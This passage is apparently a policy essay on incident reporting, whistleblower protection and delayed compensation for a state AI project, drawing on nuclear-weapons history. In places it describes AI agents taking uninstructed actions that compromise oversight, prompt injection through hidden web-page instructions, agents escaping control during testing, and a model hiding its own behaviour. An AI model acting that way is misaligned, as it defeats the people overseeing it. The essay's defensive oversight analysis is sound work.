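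The US government's standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) give a better definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

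The guidance treats actions caused by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, as a different kind of event. That distinction is sensible for research into why models misbehave, but it would work badly for deciding what to report, because staff may not know on the first day whether an attacker was involved.

Hardly any of these duties would reliably cover a government-run AI project. American states generally can't regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, as Ohio found when it tried to fine the government over Fernald. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. The White House could order its own project to report incidents, but the reports might go to the officials who set the deadlines. The federal testing centre's informal reporting to the White House, which PBS News revealed, raises a similar problem.

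### An incident procedure for a state AI project

A state AI project should have to report every control incident, near miss and attack on its models, whether it happens during training, testing or internal use, or after release. GovAI also recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents before release. At Mayak in 1953, operators who caused a chain reaction told nobody, and a rule requiring reports only after proof of serious injury would not have applied to them at first. Blandford and May find that severe nuclear accidents often follow anomalies and smaller incidents, which is the best reason to collect reports of events that did no damage.

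Staff who discover an incident should report it directly to the overseer, without needing a manager's approval, and the project should warn anyone in danger at the same time. A single point of contact would prevent confusion. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a safeguard weakness the company considered narrow, then let them return by the end of the month. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the handling of this dispute a "pickup game" and blames the lack of standard processes and shared facts. Developers who expect a penalty they consider arbitrary also have less reason to report problems early.

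| Time after staff first suspect an incident | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stop the affected work, preserve the logs and warn anyone in danger |
| Within 24 hours | Tell the overseer, even if the cause is unknown |
| Within 72 hours | Send a first written account |
| Within 15 days | Report near misses that did not need an urgent response |
| Within 30 days | The investigators publish a short account |
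| Within 90 days | The investigators publish their full report, leaving out details that would help an attacker |

These deadlines are demanding but realistic, given that Penney took 16 days and NASA's board about ten weeks. A complicated AI incident could take longer to investigate. If it does, the investigators should publish what they know and explain the delay.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help if nobody is looking for incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which a test model acted in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the affected agency heard in early October. Most of the delay came before discovery. The overseer should therefore check samples of the logs itself and measure how long the project takes to notice its own incidents.

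The logs also have to survive until someone needs them. If the project had deleted them after 30 days, an investigator in that case would have found nothing. As the system creates each log, the project should send a copy to storage that the overseer controls and the project's staff can't alter. The overseer should keep these copies for at least a year. After an incident, the project should also keep the version of the model involved, because a later version may behave differently. None of this would require giving the overseer its own copy of the weights.

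An outside team should investigate every serious incident. The team needs engineers who understand the system, but nobody who designed the failed safeguard or set the deadline should lead it. The federal guidance advises developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The overseer should have to agree that the developers have done this. At Savannah River, P-reactor was restarted on the basis of an explanation that nobody had reviewed.

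Candid reports can be dangerous for the people who write them because, as Hoefer notes, an account of what engineers knew and when would help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which protect developers who report early and honestly. American aviation already has a limited version of this protection, since courts can't use the accident board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A safe harbour should cover the report but not the underlying facts, and it should not excuse anyone who hid an incident or destroyed logs. Otherwise a project could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first.

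The investigators should write the public summary and publish it without needing the project's permission. Macmillan's government controlled both the Windscale summary and the full report, so the public couldn't compare them for thirty years. Security officials could ask to withhold particular passages under the same rules that cover the project's other secrets, and the published report should mark each omission. If the project's leaders reject a recommendation, they should have to explain why in public. The overseer should check that the project has made the changes it accepted.

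## Protecting insiders who report danger

An overseer can investigate only the problems it knows about, and people inside a project often notice a danger long before an inspector does. They can usually take a concern to a line manager, a safety office, an inspector general (who audits an agency from within but also reports to Congress), a legislator or a journalist. Insiders in the nuclear weapons programmes tried most of these routes. Several lost their funding or jobs, but some got dangerous practices changed.

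### Researchers who reported higher cancer risks

In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Thomas Mancuso, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, to study the health of workers at its plants. In 1974 a Washington State official, Samuel Milham, found an unusually high number of cancer deaths among people who had worked at Hanford. The commission wanted Mancuso to endorse a press release disputing Milham's finding. He refused because his own results were still preliminary, and in 1975 officials told him his contract would end in 1977.

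Mancuso used the remaining time to analyse the data with two British researchers, Alice Stewart and George Kneale. In 1977 they reported that radiation doses within the legal limits had raised cancer deaths at Hanford. Officials defended ending the contract by citing Mancuso's approaching retirement and reviewers' criticism of his methods. The criticism had some substance, since his estimate implied a risk per unit of dose more than ten times what INWORKS later found. However, INWORKS supports his basic claim that low doses do harm.

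Replacing a researcher after poor reviews can be legitimate. But the new researchers worked for organisations that depended on the government's nuclear contracts, and outsiders could not get the data to check their work. The energy secretary, James Watkins, did not agree to open the workers' records to independent researchers until 1990.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. In 1969 they estimated how many extra cancer deaths would occur each year if every American received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed, 1.7 millisieverts a year. They soon raised their estimate to 32,000 and called for a limit one tenth as high. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that the public would never receive a dose close to that. This was probably true, but it was also a reason to accept a lower limit, since the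 industry could have met one fairly cheaply.

A National Academies committee concluded in 1972 that the most likely figure was about 6,000 deaths. Gofman and Tamplin had therefore overestimated by a factor of about five, but the committee agreed that the limit was needlessly high. By then the commission had proposed keeping exposures near power reactors to about a hundredth of the legal limit. State governments and other critics had also pressed for this, so the two scientists deserve only part of the credit. The new rule did not cover the weapons plants. Tamplin lost most of his research staff, and Gofman lost his funding for cancer research. Both had left Livermore by the mid-1970s.

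### Casey Ruud's audits at Hanford

Casey Ruud was a safety auditor for Rockwell, which ran Hanford's plutonium-processing plants in the mid-1980s. His audits found serious violations, and when his managers did not fix them, he took his findings to the *Seattle Times*. The paper published them in October 1986, and the Department of Energy shut two plutonium plants that month. Workers had also just broken a rule meant to prevent criticality accidents, so the newspaper's reporting was not the only cause of the shutdown.

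Ruud testified to Congress the following year. Westinghouse, which had taken over from Rockwell, laid him off in 1988, and his legal complaint was still pending at the Labor Department in 1997. He later worked for the state regulator and then for the Department of Energy itself, where he helped show that waste from Hanford's tanks had travelled further through the soil than officials had admitted.

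### Bob Peurifoy's campaign at Sandia

Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development there in 1973 and was alarmed by the accident reports he read. Sandia's tests had shown that a fire could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, so current might reach a bomb's detonators by an unplanned path. The laboratory already had a remedy, which combined barriers against stray current, parts that would fail early in a fire and disable the weapon, and an arming signal that would not occur naturally.

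New weapons needed Peurifoy's signature to enter service, and he refused to sign for any that lacked these devices. The first bomb to include them joined the stockpile in 1976. But he had no authority over weapons the armed forces already held. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission recommending that the military modify or retire many of them, and officials responded by commissioning studies. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the armed services also stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents.

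Between 1975 and 1990 Peurifoy and his colleagues briefed about 5,000 people, using burnt circuit boards as props. The military reasonably objected that modifying the old weapons was expensive, that replacements were on the way, and that some earlier safety devices had made weapons unreliable. But in 1988 bombers on alert were still carrying about 1,000 missiles with a warhead that Fowler had named in his letter 14 years earlier.

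In 1989 Peurifoy got half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia. Glenn spoke to Watkins, and Watkins spoke to the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Cheney took the missiles off alert in June 1990, a few weeks after the *Washington Post* reported on the dispute. Peurifoy never resigned or went public, and he kept his job despite a poor appraisal in 1989.

He succeeded from inside, but he needed a senator's help and probably benefited from a leak to the newspaper. The country was also lucky during the 16 years this took. In 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

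### Mayak's doctors and Alexander Nikitin

The neurologist Angelina Guskova began treating Mayak's workers in 1949. She and her colleagues used blood tests and symptoms to identify workers whose health was failing, and had them moved to jobs with less radiation exposure. Mayak's doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 workers, and many recovered at least partly after a transfer. Guskova's career doesn't seem to have suffered. She later moved to a leading institute in Moscow, and in 1986 she treated firefighters from Chernobyl.

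Moving a sick worker did not make the workplace safer for the replacement. Secrecy also limited what the doctors could tell their patients. They could do little for the villagers along the Techa, because Guskova's authority covered the plant's employees but not its waste.

Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who had inspected nuclear safety for the Defence Ministry, took a much greater risk. In the mid-1990s he helped Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, write a report on radioactive waste in Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him in February 1996 and charged him with treason, relying partly on secret decrees. He argued that the information came from open sources. He spent ten months in jail. A court acquitted him in December 1999, and the prosecution's last appeal failed in September 2000. Western governments later paid to dismantle many of the fleet's old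 submarines, though they had other reasons to do so.

| Insider | Main route | Result | Time taken | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancuso | Published research | Outside access to workers' records | 13 years | Lost his contract |
| Gofman and Tamplin | Public argument | Tighter rules for power reactors | 2 years to a proposal | Lost staff and funding |
| Ruud | Managers, then the press | Two plants shut | Less than a month after publication | Laid off |
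| Peurifoy, new weapons | His own signature | Safety devices included | About 3 years | Little |
| Peurifoy, old weapons | Line management, then a senator | Missiles taken off alert | 16 years | Poor appraisal |
| Guskova | Medical authority | Workers moved | Probably weeks or months | Apparently none |
| Nikitin | Foreign organisation | Publicity, and perhaps foreign aid | Several years | Ten months in jail |

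The insiders got results fastest when they had formal power over the work or got the attention of someone who did. Peurifoy used the same evidence in both of his campaigns but got results about five times faster in the one where production needed his signature. These are famous cases, though, and people who gave up or whose managers fixed the problem at once left little record.

### Legal protection for contractors' staff

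In 1978 Congress protected employees of nuclear power companies who reported dangers. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that this law did not cover contractors' employees at Savannah River, so once again a rule for civilian plants did not apply to weapons plants. Congress extended the protection to these employees in 1992, and the Department of Energy set up its own complaints process the same year. A broader law, which took effect temporarily in 2013 and became permanent in 2016, protects most federal contractors' employees if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees who face retaliation can complain to an inspector general.

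These laws can compensate people, but slowly. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at Hanford's waste treatment plant, warned in 2010 that its tanks might not mix their contents safely. His employer, URS, removed him from the project within days. He wrote to an outside safety board, which found in 2011 that managers were suppressing technical dissent. URS laid him off in 2013. In 2015 it paid him $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

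In 2016, Congress's auditors found that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. It had also done little about contractors whose employees were afraid to speak up, partly because it had never defined what would count as evidence of such fear. During the audit, Savannah River's contractor fired Sandra Black, who ran its programme for employees' concerns. She said she was fired for talking to the auditors, which the company denied. If the person who receives complaints is afraid of retaliation, other employees have little reason to trust the programme.

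Officials can also punish a contractor's employee by asking the contractor to do it. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, which came out of committee in December 2025, aims to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal. A similar gap in protection would matter a great deal in a state AI project that used contractors.

### Retaliation through security clearances

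People on a secret project need a clearance to do their jobs, so an employer can end the career of someone who reports a danger by getting their clearance suspended, without mentioning the report. Courts offer little help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

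Richard Levernier ran mock terrorist attacks on American nuclear weapons sites for the Department of Energy and reported that the guards often failed. In 2000 the department suspended his clearance after he gave an unclassified document to the press. The federal office that protects whistleblowers later took his side, but it had no power to restore the clearance, and he never worked in the field again.

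A 2012 presidential directive forbade agencies from using security clearances to punish people who report through approved channels, and Congress put similar rules into law in 2014. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Managers can also leave the clearance in place and decide that the employee no longer needs to know certain facts, which is roughly how the armed services dealt with Peurifoy.

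### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

AI companies already have disputes like these, even without classified work. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

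OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish specifics.

The researchers gave their accounts in public posts and a four-page letter. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.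 The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. Both could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to outsiders can easily break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a memo with outside researchers after removing its confidential contents.

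The three researchers said their dismissals from OpenAI had made colleagues afraid to speak, which could happen even if the company had good reasons for dismissing them. If someone outside the company had reviewed the evidence first, they could have reassured the staff or stopped an unfair decision. A secret project would have many more rules about information than OpenAI, so a manager who wanted to remove a critic could usually find one the critic had broken.

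### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

Regulators with the legal power to demand information may still need insiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, an employee might be the only person who could tell the state what was missing.

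California's SB 53 protects some of these employees if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects these employees if they report that a company has broken the law's own safety requirements.

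*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for its whistleblower protections. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't list private evaluators among the people who may receive reports, so it probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR.

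The federal bill, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. It would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center says employees who suffer retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

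The bill is not law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no step after May 15, 2025, when the Senate sent the bill to a committee. In June 2026 its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, introduced nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the proposal's best chance of a vote, and note that the amendment also covers contractors.

### Which protections would survive classification

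In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to accept public warnings as a last resort. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), covers people who share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". In a classified project, sharing such information could be a crime, and American law has no general defence for leaks that serve the public interest.

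| Protection | Who it covers | If the AI work were classified |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety staff at AI companies | Internal reports could continue, but California officials might lack clearance to receive details |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI companies' staff | Useful only if the recipient has the right clearance |
| Federal contractor law | Most contractors' staff | Gives no right to disclose secrets and excludes intelligence agencies |
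| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most government staff | Allows secret reports to an inspector general, but excludes intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence whistleblower laws | Intelligence agencies' staff and contractors | Designed for secrets, with reports to an inspector general and congressional committees |

An employee's rights would therefore depend heavily on which agency ran the project. If the government moved it from the Department of Energy to the National Security Agency (NSA), staff could lose some protections even if their work stayed the same.

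The inspector general is the most useful route in the table, but it isn't fully independent. President Trump dismissed the Department of Energy's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Cooperating with an inspector general is not always safe either. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a wasteful surveillance programme and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

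### When automation leaves few people to object

Automation could reduce the number of people who see a danger. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If only five know, it falls to about 23%. These figures are rough, because colleagues influence each other. A small team also makes anonymity nearly impossible.

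A project that needs few people loses less if some of them refuse to continue. The experts it still needs might each have more influence, though, because they would be harder to replace. That would help only if they understood the work and were willing to use their influence, and officials could choose people who were unwilling.

The project could instruct its AI agents to report dangers to the overseer, and this seems worth trying. But the project would also train those agents and could, even by accident, make them less likely to report. A model hiding its own behaviour would be unlikely to report itself. Agents might also send so many false alarms that nobody read them. The project would be safer if it also kept a minimum number of people from different teams who could see all of the work and were guaranteed another government job if they left.

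### A checklist for a cleared reporting channel

1. Let everyone who works on the project use the channel, including contractors, former staff and people outside the safety team.
2. Send reports straight to the overseer. The staff who receive them need clearance for every part of the project, so that nobody can block a report by calling it too secret.
3. Provide a second route to named members of Congress with cleared staff, in case the overseer does not respond within 14 days or is part of the problem.
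4. Accept any reasonable belief that there is a substantial and specific danger. The employee should not have to identify a broken law or predict a catastrophe.
5. Give staff a way to report that the project cannot monitor, and store their names separately from their reports. Warn people in small teams that the details may still identify them.
6. Acknowledge each report within a day and explain the overseer's decision within 30 days.
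7. Require the overseer's agreement before anyone dismisses, transfers or removes access from a person who reported a danger in the past year. In a real security emergency the project could suspend access immediately, with full pay, and the overseer would review the evidence within ten days.
8. Make the employer prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. The government should not repay a contractor's legal costs if the contractor loses.
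9. Publish the number of reports, the response times and any findings of retaliation every year. If there are no reports, the overseer should survey the staff anonymously to find out why.

The people who receive reports must keep them secret. Outside evaluators already follow strict rules for handling companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes individual training for new staff, who are told not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. A government channel could add security clearances and criminal penalties.

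Some reports will be wrong, and a rival's agent or an angry employee could use the reporting channel to delay the project. A report alone should therefore pause only the task it concerns, for up to 72 hours, while the overseer checks the logs. A longer pause should require some supporting evidence.

| Type of report | What the overseer does | What happens to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Requires a fix and checks it | Full protection |
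| Honest but mistaken | Explains the mistake and keeps a record, in case others report the same thing | Full protection |
| Right about the danger, wrong about its size | Acts on the part that is right, as the commission did with reactor limits | Full protection |
| True, but made out of spite | Judges the evidence and ignores the motive | Protection for the report, but not for unrelated misconduct |
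| Knowingly false | Ends the pause and looks for signs of sabotage | Discipline, but only after someone outside the project confirms that the employee lied |

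## Preparing for harm that comes to light decades later

Insiders can report only the dangers they notice, and much of the harm from the plutonium plants took years to appear. A cancer may develop 20 years after the radiation exposure that caused it. Victims then had to wait for the government to admit the exposure, for someone in authority to accept that it could have made them ill, and for a court or a legislature to order payment.

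| Group | Exposure began | Official admission | Illness linked to exposure | Payment | Years from exposure to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's neighbours | 1944 | 1986 | 2005, for two people | Last settlements in 2015 | About 70 |
| American uranium miners | Late 1940s | 1960 | 1960 | Law of 1990 | Over 40 |
| American weapons workers | 1940s | 2000 | 1977, but disputed | From 2001 | Over 55 |
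| Techa villagers | 1949 | About 1990 | 1990s | Law of 1993 | 44 |
| People under Mayak's 1957 plume | 1957 | 1989 | Still uncertain | Law of 1993 | 36 |

The delay came at different steps in the two cases. Hanford's neighbours waited 42 years for an admission and another 29 for the last settlements. The government had good evidence of harm to the miners by 1960 but took 30 more years to offer them compensation.

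### Hanford's neighbours

In early 1986 the Department of Energy responded to activists' requests by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations, according to ACHRE. *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*, a reporter's account in The Spokesman-Review, describes using the Freedom of Information Act to force the release and going to court for some of the most sensitive pages that followed. The reporters calculated that Hanford had released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine, and researchers later put the total at 740,000.

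That total told no individual what dose they had received. To estimate doses, researchers had to work out four things in turn:

1. How much iodine the plant released, and when.
2. Where the wind carried it and how much settled on pasture.
3. How much got into milk and other food.
4. Where each person lived, and what they ate and drank.

The first step depended on secret production records. In December 1989 the Energy Department agreed to make public how much plutonium Hanford produced from 1944 to 1960, because the scientists overseeing the study had asked for the figures. The Los Angeles Times article *Energy Dept. to Lift Plutonium Secrecy* calls the decision unprecedented. Even then, Heeb's detailed estimate of the early radioactive releases was not ready until April 1993.

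Congress ordered the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study (HTDS) in 1988. According to the CDC's *HTDS Guide*, researchers started with 5,199 birth records and found 3,440 participants who were willing to take part and could provide enough information. Doctors then examined their thyroids.

The final report came out in 2002 and found no relationship between dose and any thyroid disease. CDC says any extra risk from the iodine was probably too small for the best available methods to detect, but that the result doesn't prove the iodine did no harm. The delay may have made the study less sensitive, because its dose estimates depended partly on what families remembered about a child's milk some 45 years earlier. Errors in those memories usually make a real effect look smaller.

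Neighbours had been suing Hanford's contractors since the early 1990s. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997* records that the contractors did not dispute the releases. They argued that the government had been in charge of safety, and that nobody could definitely link the iodine to a particular person's cancer.

The trial judge threw out most of the claims because the neighbours could not show that radiation had at least doubled their risk. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2002, and the judge then left the case because of a conflict of interest. In 2005 a jury heard a few test claims and found that radiation had caused two people's thyroid cancer, as Archives West's *Hanford Litigation Office records, approximately 1950-2015* describes. The jury awarded them about $545,000 in total.

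As many as 5,000 people had claims around 2000, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*. By the time the case ended in October 2015, the roughly 3,000 remaining claimants had settled or given up (King 2015, in *Hanford 'Downwinders' Case Ends After Decades In Court*). The settlement terms are secret. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Downwinders' Struggle for Justice*, a speaker on the neighbours' side says the contractors spent $80 million on their defence, which the government covered under its indemnity. If that is right, the defence cost nearly 150 times what the jury awarded.

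### The uranium miners

The uranium miners' case is worse, because government doctors were watching them as they fell ill. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission promised to buy all the ore mined, at a guaranteed price. ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* describes the resulting rush to the Colorado Plateau. The ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in badly ventilated mines.

The danger was not new. Miners in the mountains between Bohemia and Saxony had been dying young of lung disease for centuries, according to a 1952 government report that the judge quoted in a later lawsuit (Copple 1984, in *Begay v. United States*). The US Public Health Service began studying American miners around 1950 because it suspected that the work caused lung cancer. The study included 3,238 white miners and 757 others, mostly Navajo, according to NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace health. Mine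 owners gave the doctors access on the understanding that they would not alarm the workers, so the doctors examined the men without warning them.

In December 1960 the Public Health Service told the governors of four western states that uranium miners were dying of lung cancer at five times the rate among American men in general (Time's *Uranium Miners' Cancer*). The federal government did not set a radon limit for the mines until 1967. Better ventilation would have removed much of the gas, and miners who knew about the risk could have demanded it or found other work.

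Navajo miners sued the government and lost in 1984. Judge Copple ruled that the decision not to warn them was a policy choice, for which the government was immune from suit. Congress apologised and offered compensation in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990.

### People near Mayak

Soviet doctors also examined villagers along the Techa for decades without telling them why. After the admissions around 1990, a 1993 Russian law gave monthly payments and medical benefits to people exposed by the dumping or the 1957 explosion. Parliament rewrote the law in 1998 and tied some benefits to a person's estimated dose.

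Some people still lived by the river after the admission. The Soviet authorities had left the people of Muslyumovo where they were, and Russia's nuclear agency did not begin a general resettlement until 2006. Many families moved to a new settlement about two kilometres away. Russia's total compensation is hard to calculate, partly because much of it comes as benefits such as free medicine.

### How compensation deals with uncertain causes

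Doctors usually can't tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer. They can only compare rates. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 would normally get a certain cancer, but after exposure 20 do. The excess relative risk (ERR) is the number of extra cases divided by the normal number, so here it is 10/10, or 1. Ten of the 20 cases are extra, so each patient has a 50% chance that radiation was the cause. The general rule is:

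Probability of causation = ERR ÷ (1 + ERR)

Statisticians object that radiation may also bring forward a cancer that would have appeared later anyway, in which case the rule underestimates radiation's role. The rule is still the standard method, and it gives very different answers for different groups.

| Person with cancer | ERR | Chance that radiation was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Western nuclear worker in INWORKS, average external dose | 0.008 | 0.8% |
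| Mayak worker, average external dose | 0.04 | 4% |
| Hanford neighbour with thyroid cancer, average dose | 1.3 | 57% |
| Uranium miner with lung cancer, using the 1960 figure | 4 | 80% |

The Hanford row uses an excess relative risk (ERR) of 7.7 per gray, from a 1995 analysis by Elaine Ron and colleagues of people exposed to X-rays and gamma rays as children. Iodine-131 may do less damage than X-rays or gamma rays at the same dose, and the Hanford study implies an ERR close to zero. A claim could therefore succeed or fail depending on which study the court believed.

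The estimate in the miners' row is more robust. Many miners smoked, which makes radon's effect look larger than it was. But even if smoking alone had doubled their death rate, mining would have multiplied it by another 2.5, and the chance that mining caused a given death would be 60%. Scientific doubt therefore can't explain why the miners waited until 1990.

In 2000 the American government conceded that weapons work had made some of its employees ill, and Congress passed a law to compensate them. The scheme opened in July 2001 and offered $150,000 plus medical costs (EHS Today's *$293 Million in Compensation Paid Out to Nuclear Weapon Workers*). For most cancers, officials reconstruct the worker's radiation dose and pay if the probability that it caused the cancer is at least 50%. They calculate that probability from the top of a 99% range rather than the best estimate, so uncertainty counts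 in the worker's favour. For example, if the best estimate of the excess relative risk is 0.2, the probability is 17%, but if the risk could plausibly be as high as 1.1, officials use 52% and the worker gets paid.

When the records are too poor to reconstruct doses, officials can place a group of workers in a "special exposure cohort". Members with one of 22 listed cancers qualify without a dose calculation. About 70% of successful cancer claims under this part of the law have come through these cohorts, so bad record-keeping became very expensive for the government. Officials are still adding cohorts. *Department of Labor's Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety* (Hanauer, 2026) lists a new one for people who worked at Savannah River as recently as 1991 to 1993.

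RECA takes a simpler approach and pays a fixed sum to anyone in a listed group. The Justice Department's web page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014, since updated) explains that claimants don't have to prove causation, only that they have a listed disease and lived or worked in a listed place for long enough. This is quick and humane, but it pays many people whose cancer had another cause and excludes people just outside the boundary. It also depends on old paperwork. Under the rules before 2025, officials rejected about a quarter of the claims they decided.

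The all-or-nothing threshold for weapons workers is also unfair. If 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance that radiation caused their illness, it caused about 200 of the cases, but under a strict 50% rule none of the patients gets anything. A British scheme for nuclear workers reduces this unfairness by making partial payments from 20%, rising to full payment at 50%. That seems the fairest of the three approaches where dose records are good, but where they are bad, a list is probably better than a calculation nobody can trust.

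### What the United States has paid and still owes

RECA stopped taking claims in June 2024. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 07/17/2025* (2025) lists $2.74 billion approved for 42,580 claims by July 2025, including $708 million for uranium miners. Congress renewed RECA on July 4, 2025, and raised the payment for "downwinders", people who lived downwind of the bomb tests, from $50,000 to $100,000. It also extended coverage to New Mexico, where the first bomb test took place in 1945, to uranium workers employed up to 1990, and to people who lived near certain dumps of Manhattan Project waste.

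By mid-November 2026, more than 67,000 people had filed claims, and the Justice Department had approved over 14,000 claims worth more than $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). People can apply until the end of 2027, and the fund closes a year later (*Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*). The department will have to work faster to finish by then, since it took 16 months to approve the first 14,000 claims.

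People who lived near Hanford are still not on the list, which covers fallout from bomb tests but not iodine from a plutonium plant. Politics as well as radiation determines who is on the list, and it may change again. Obee (2026), in *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, reports that Guam's delegate to Congress introduced another expansion bill in August 2026.

The weapons workers' scheme is much larger. Hanauer puts its payments at $32.98 billion by August 2026, about half of it for medical bills. Together the two schemes have awarded nearly $37 billion.

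Cleaning up the sites will cost far more. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's liability at $538.6 billion on September 30, 2025. GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* gives the department's estimate as another $641 billion to $840 billion over 75 years. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the Treasury's leaves out cleanup at sites where nobody yet has a feasible method. The department's auditors also would not vouch for the estimates at Hanford and three other sites (DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*).

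The old legal split between radioactive and chemical waste slows the work, because Hanford's tanks hold 54 million gallons of both mixed together. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* attributes delays and billions of dollars in extra costs to disputes over who regulates what. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) projects that Hanford's cleanup will finish in 2086 if Congress provides enough money, which would be 142 years after the plant started up.

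### Whether late payment deterred anyone

There is little reason to think these payments made anyone more careful at the time. A manager who was 40 in 1945 would have been 85 when RECA passed and 100 when the Hanford jury gave its verdict. Taxpayers paid, and most of them had no part in the decisions.

Delay would have weakened the incentive to prevent harm even for a producer that expected to pay for it. At 5% interest, a company that owes $100 million in 45 years can cover it by setting aside $11 million today. Hanford's contractors did not need to set aside even that much, because the government had indemnified them.

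Fear of claims could also make officials more secretive, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947. Liability is therefore a poor deterrent if the producer controls the evidence. Late compensation is still worth paying because it buys medical care for people who need it, but it can't replace regulation.

### What a state AI project could do at the start

A project can make later justice much easier by deciding now which records to keep. The year of logs needed to investigate sudden incidents is too short for harm that takes decades to appear. The project should also keep a copy of every model it puts into use, along with a list of its training data, its test results and the software needed to run it. Storing these is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The copies need the same protection as any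 other weights, because an old model can still be dangerous.

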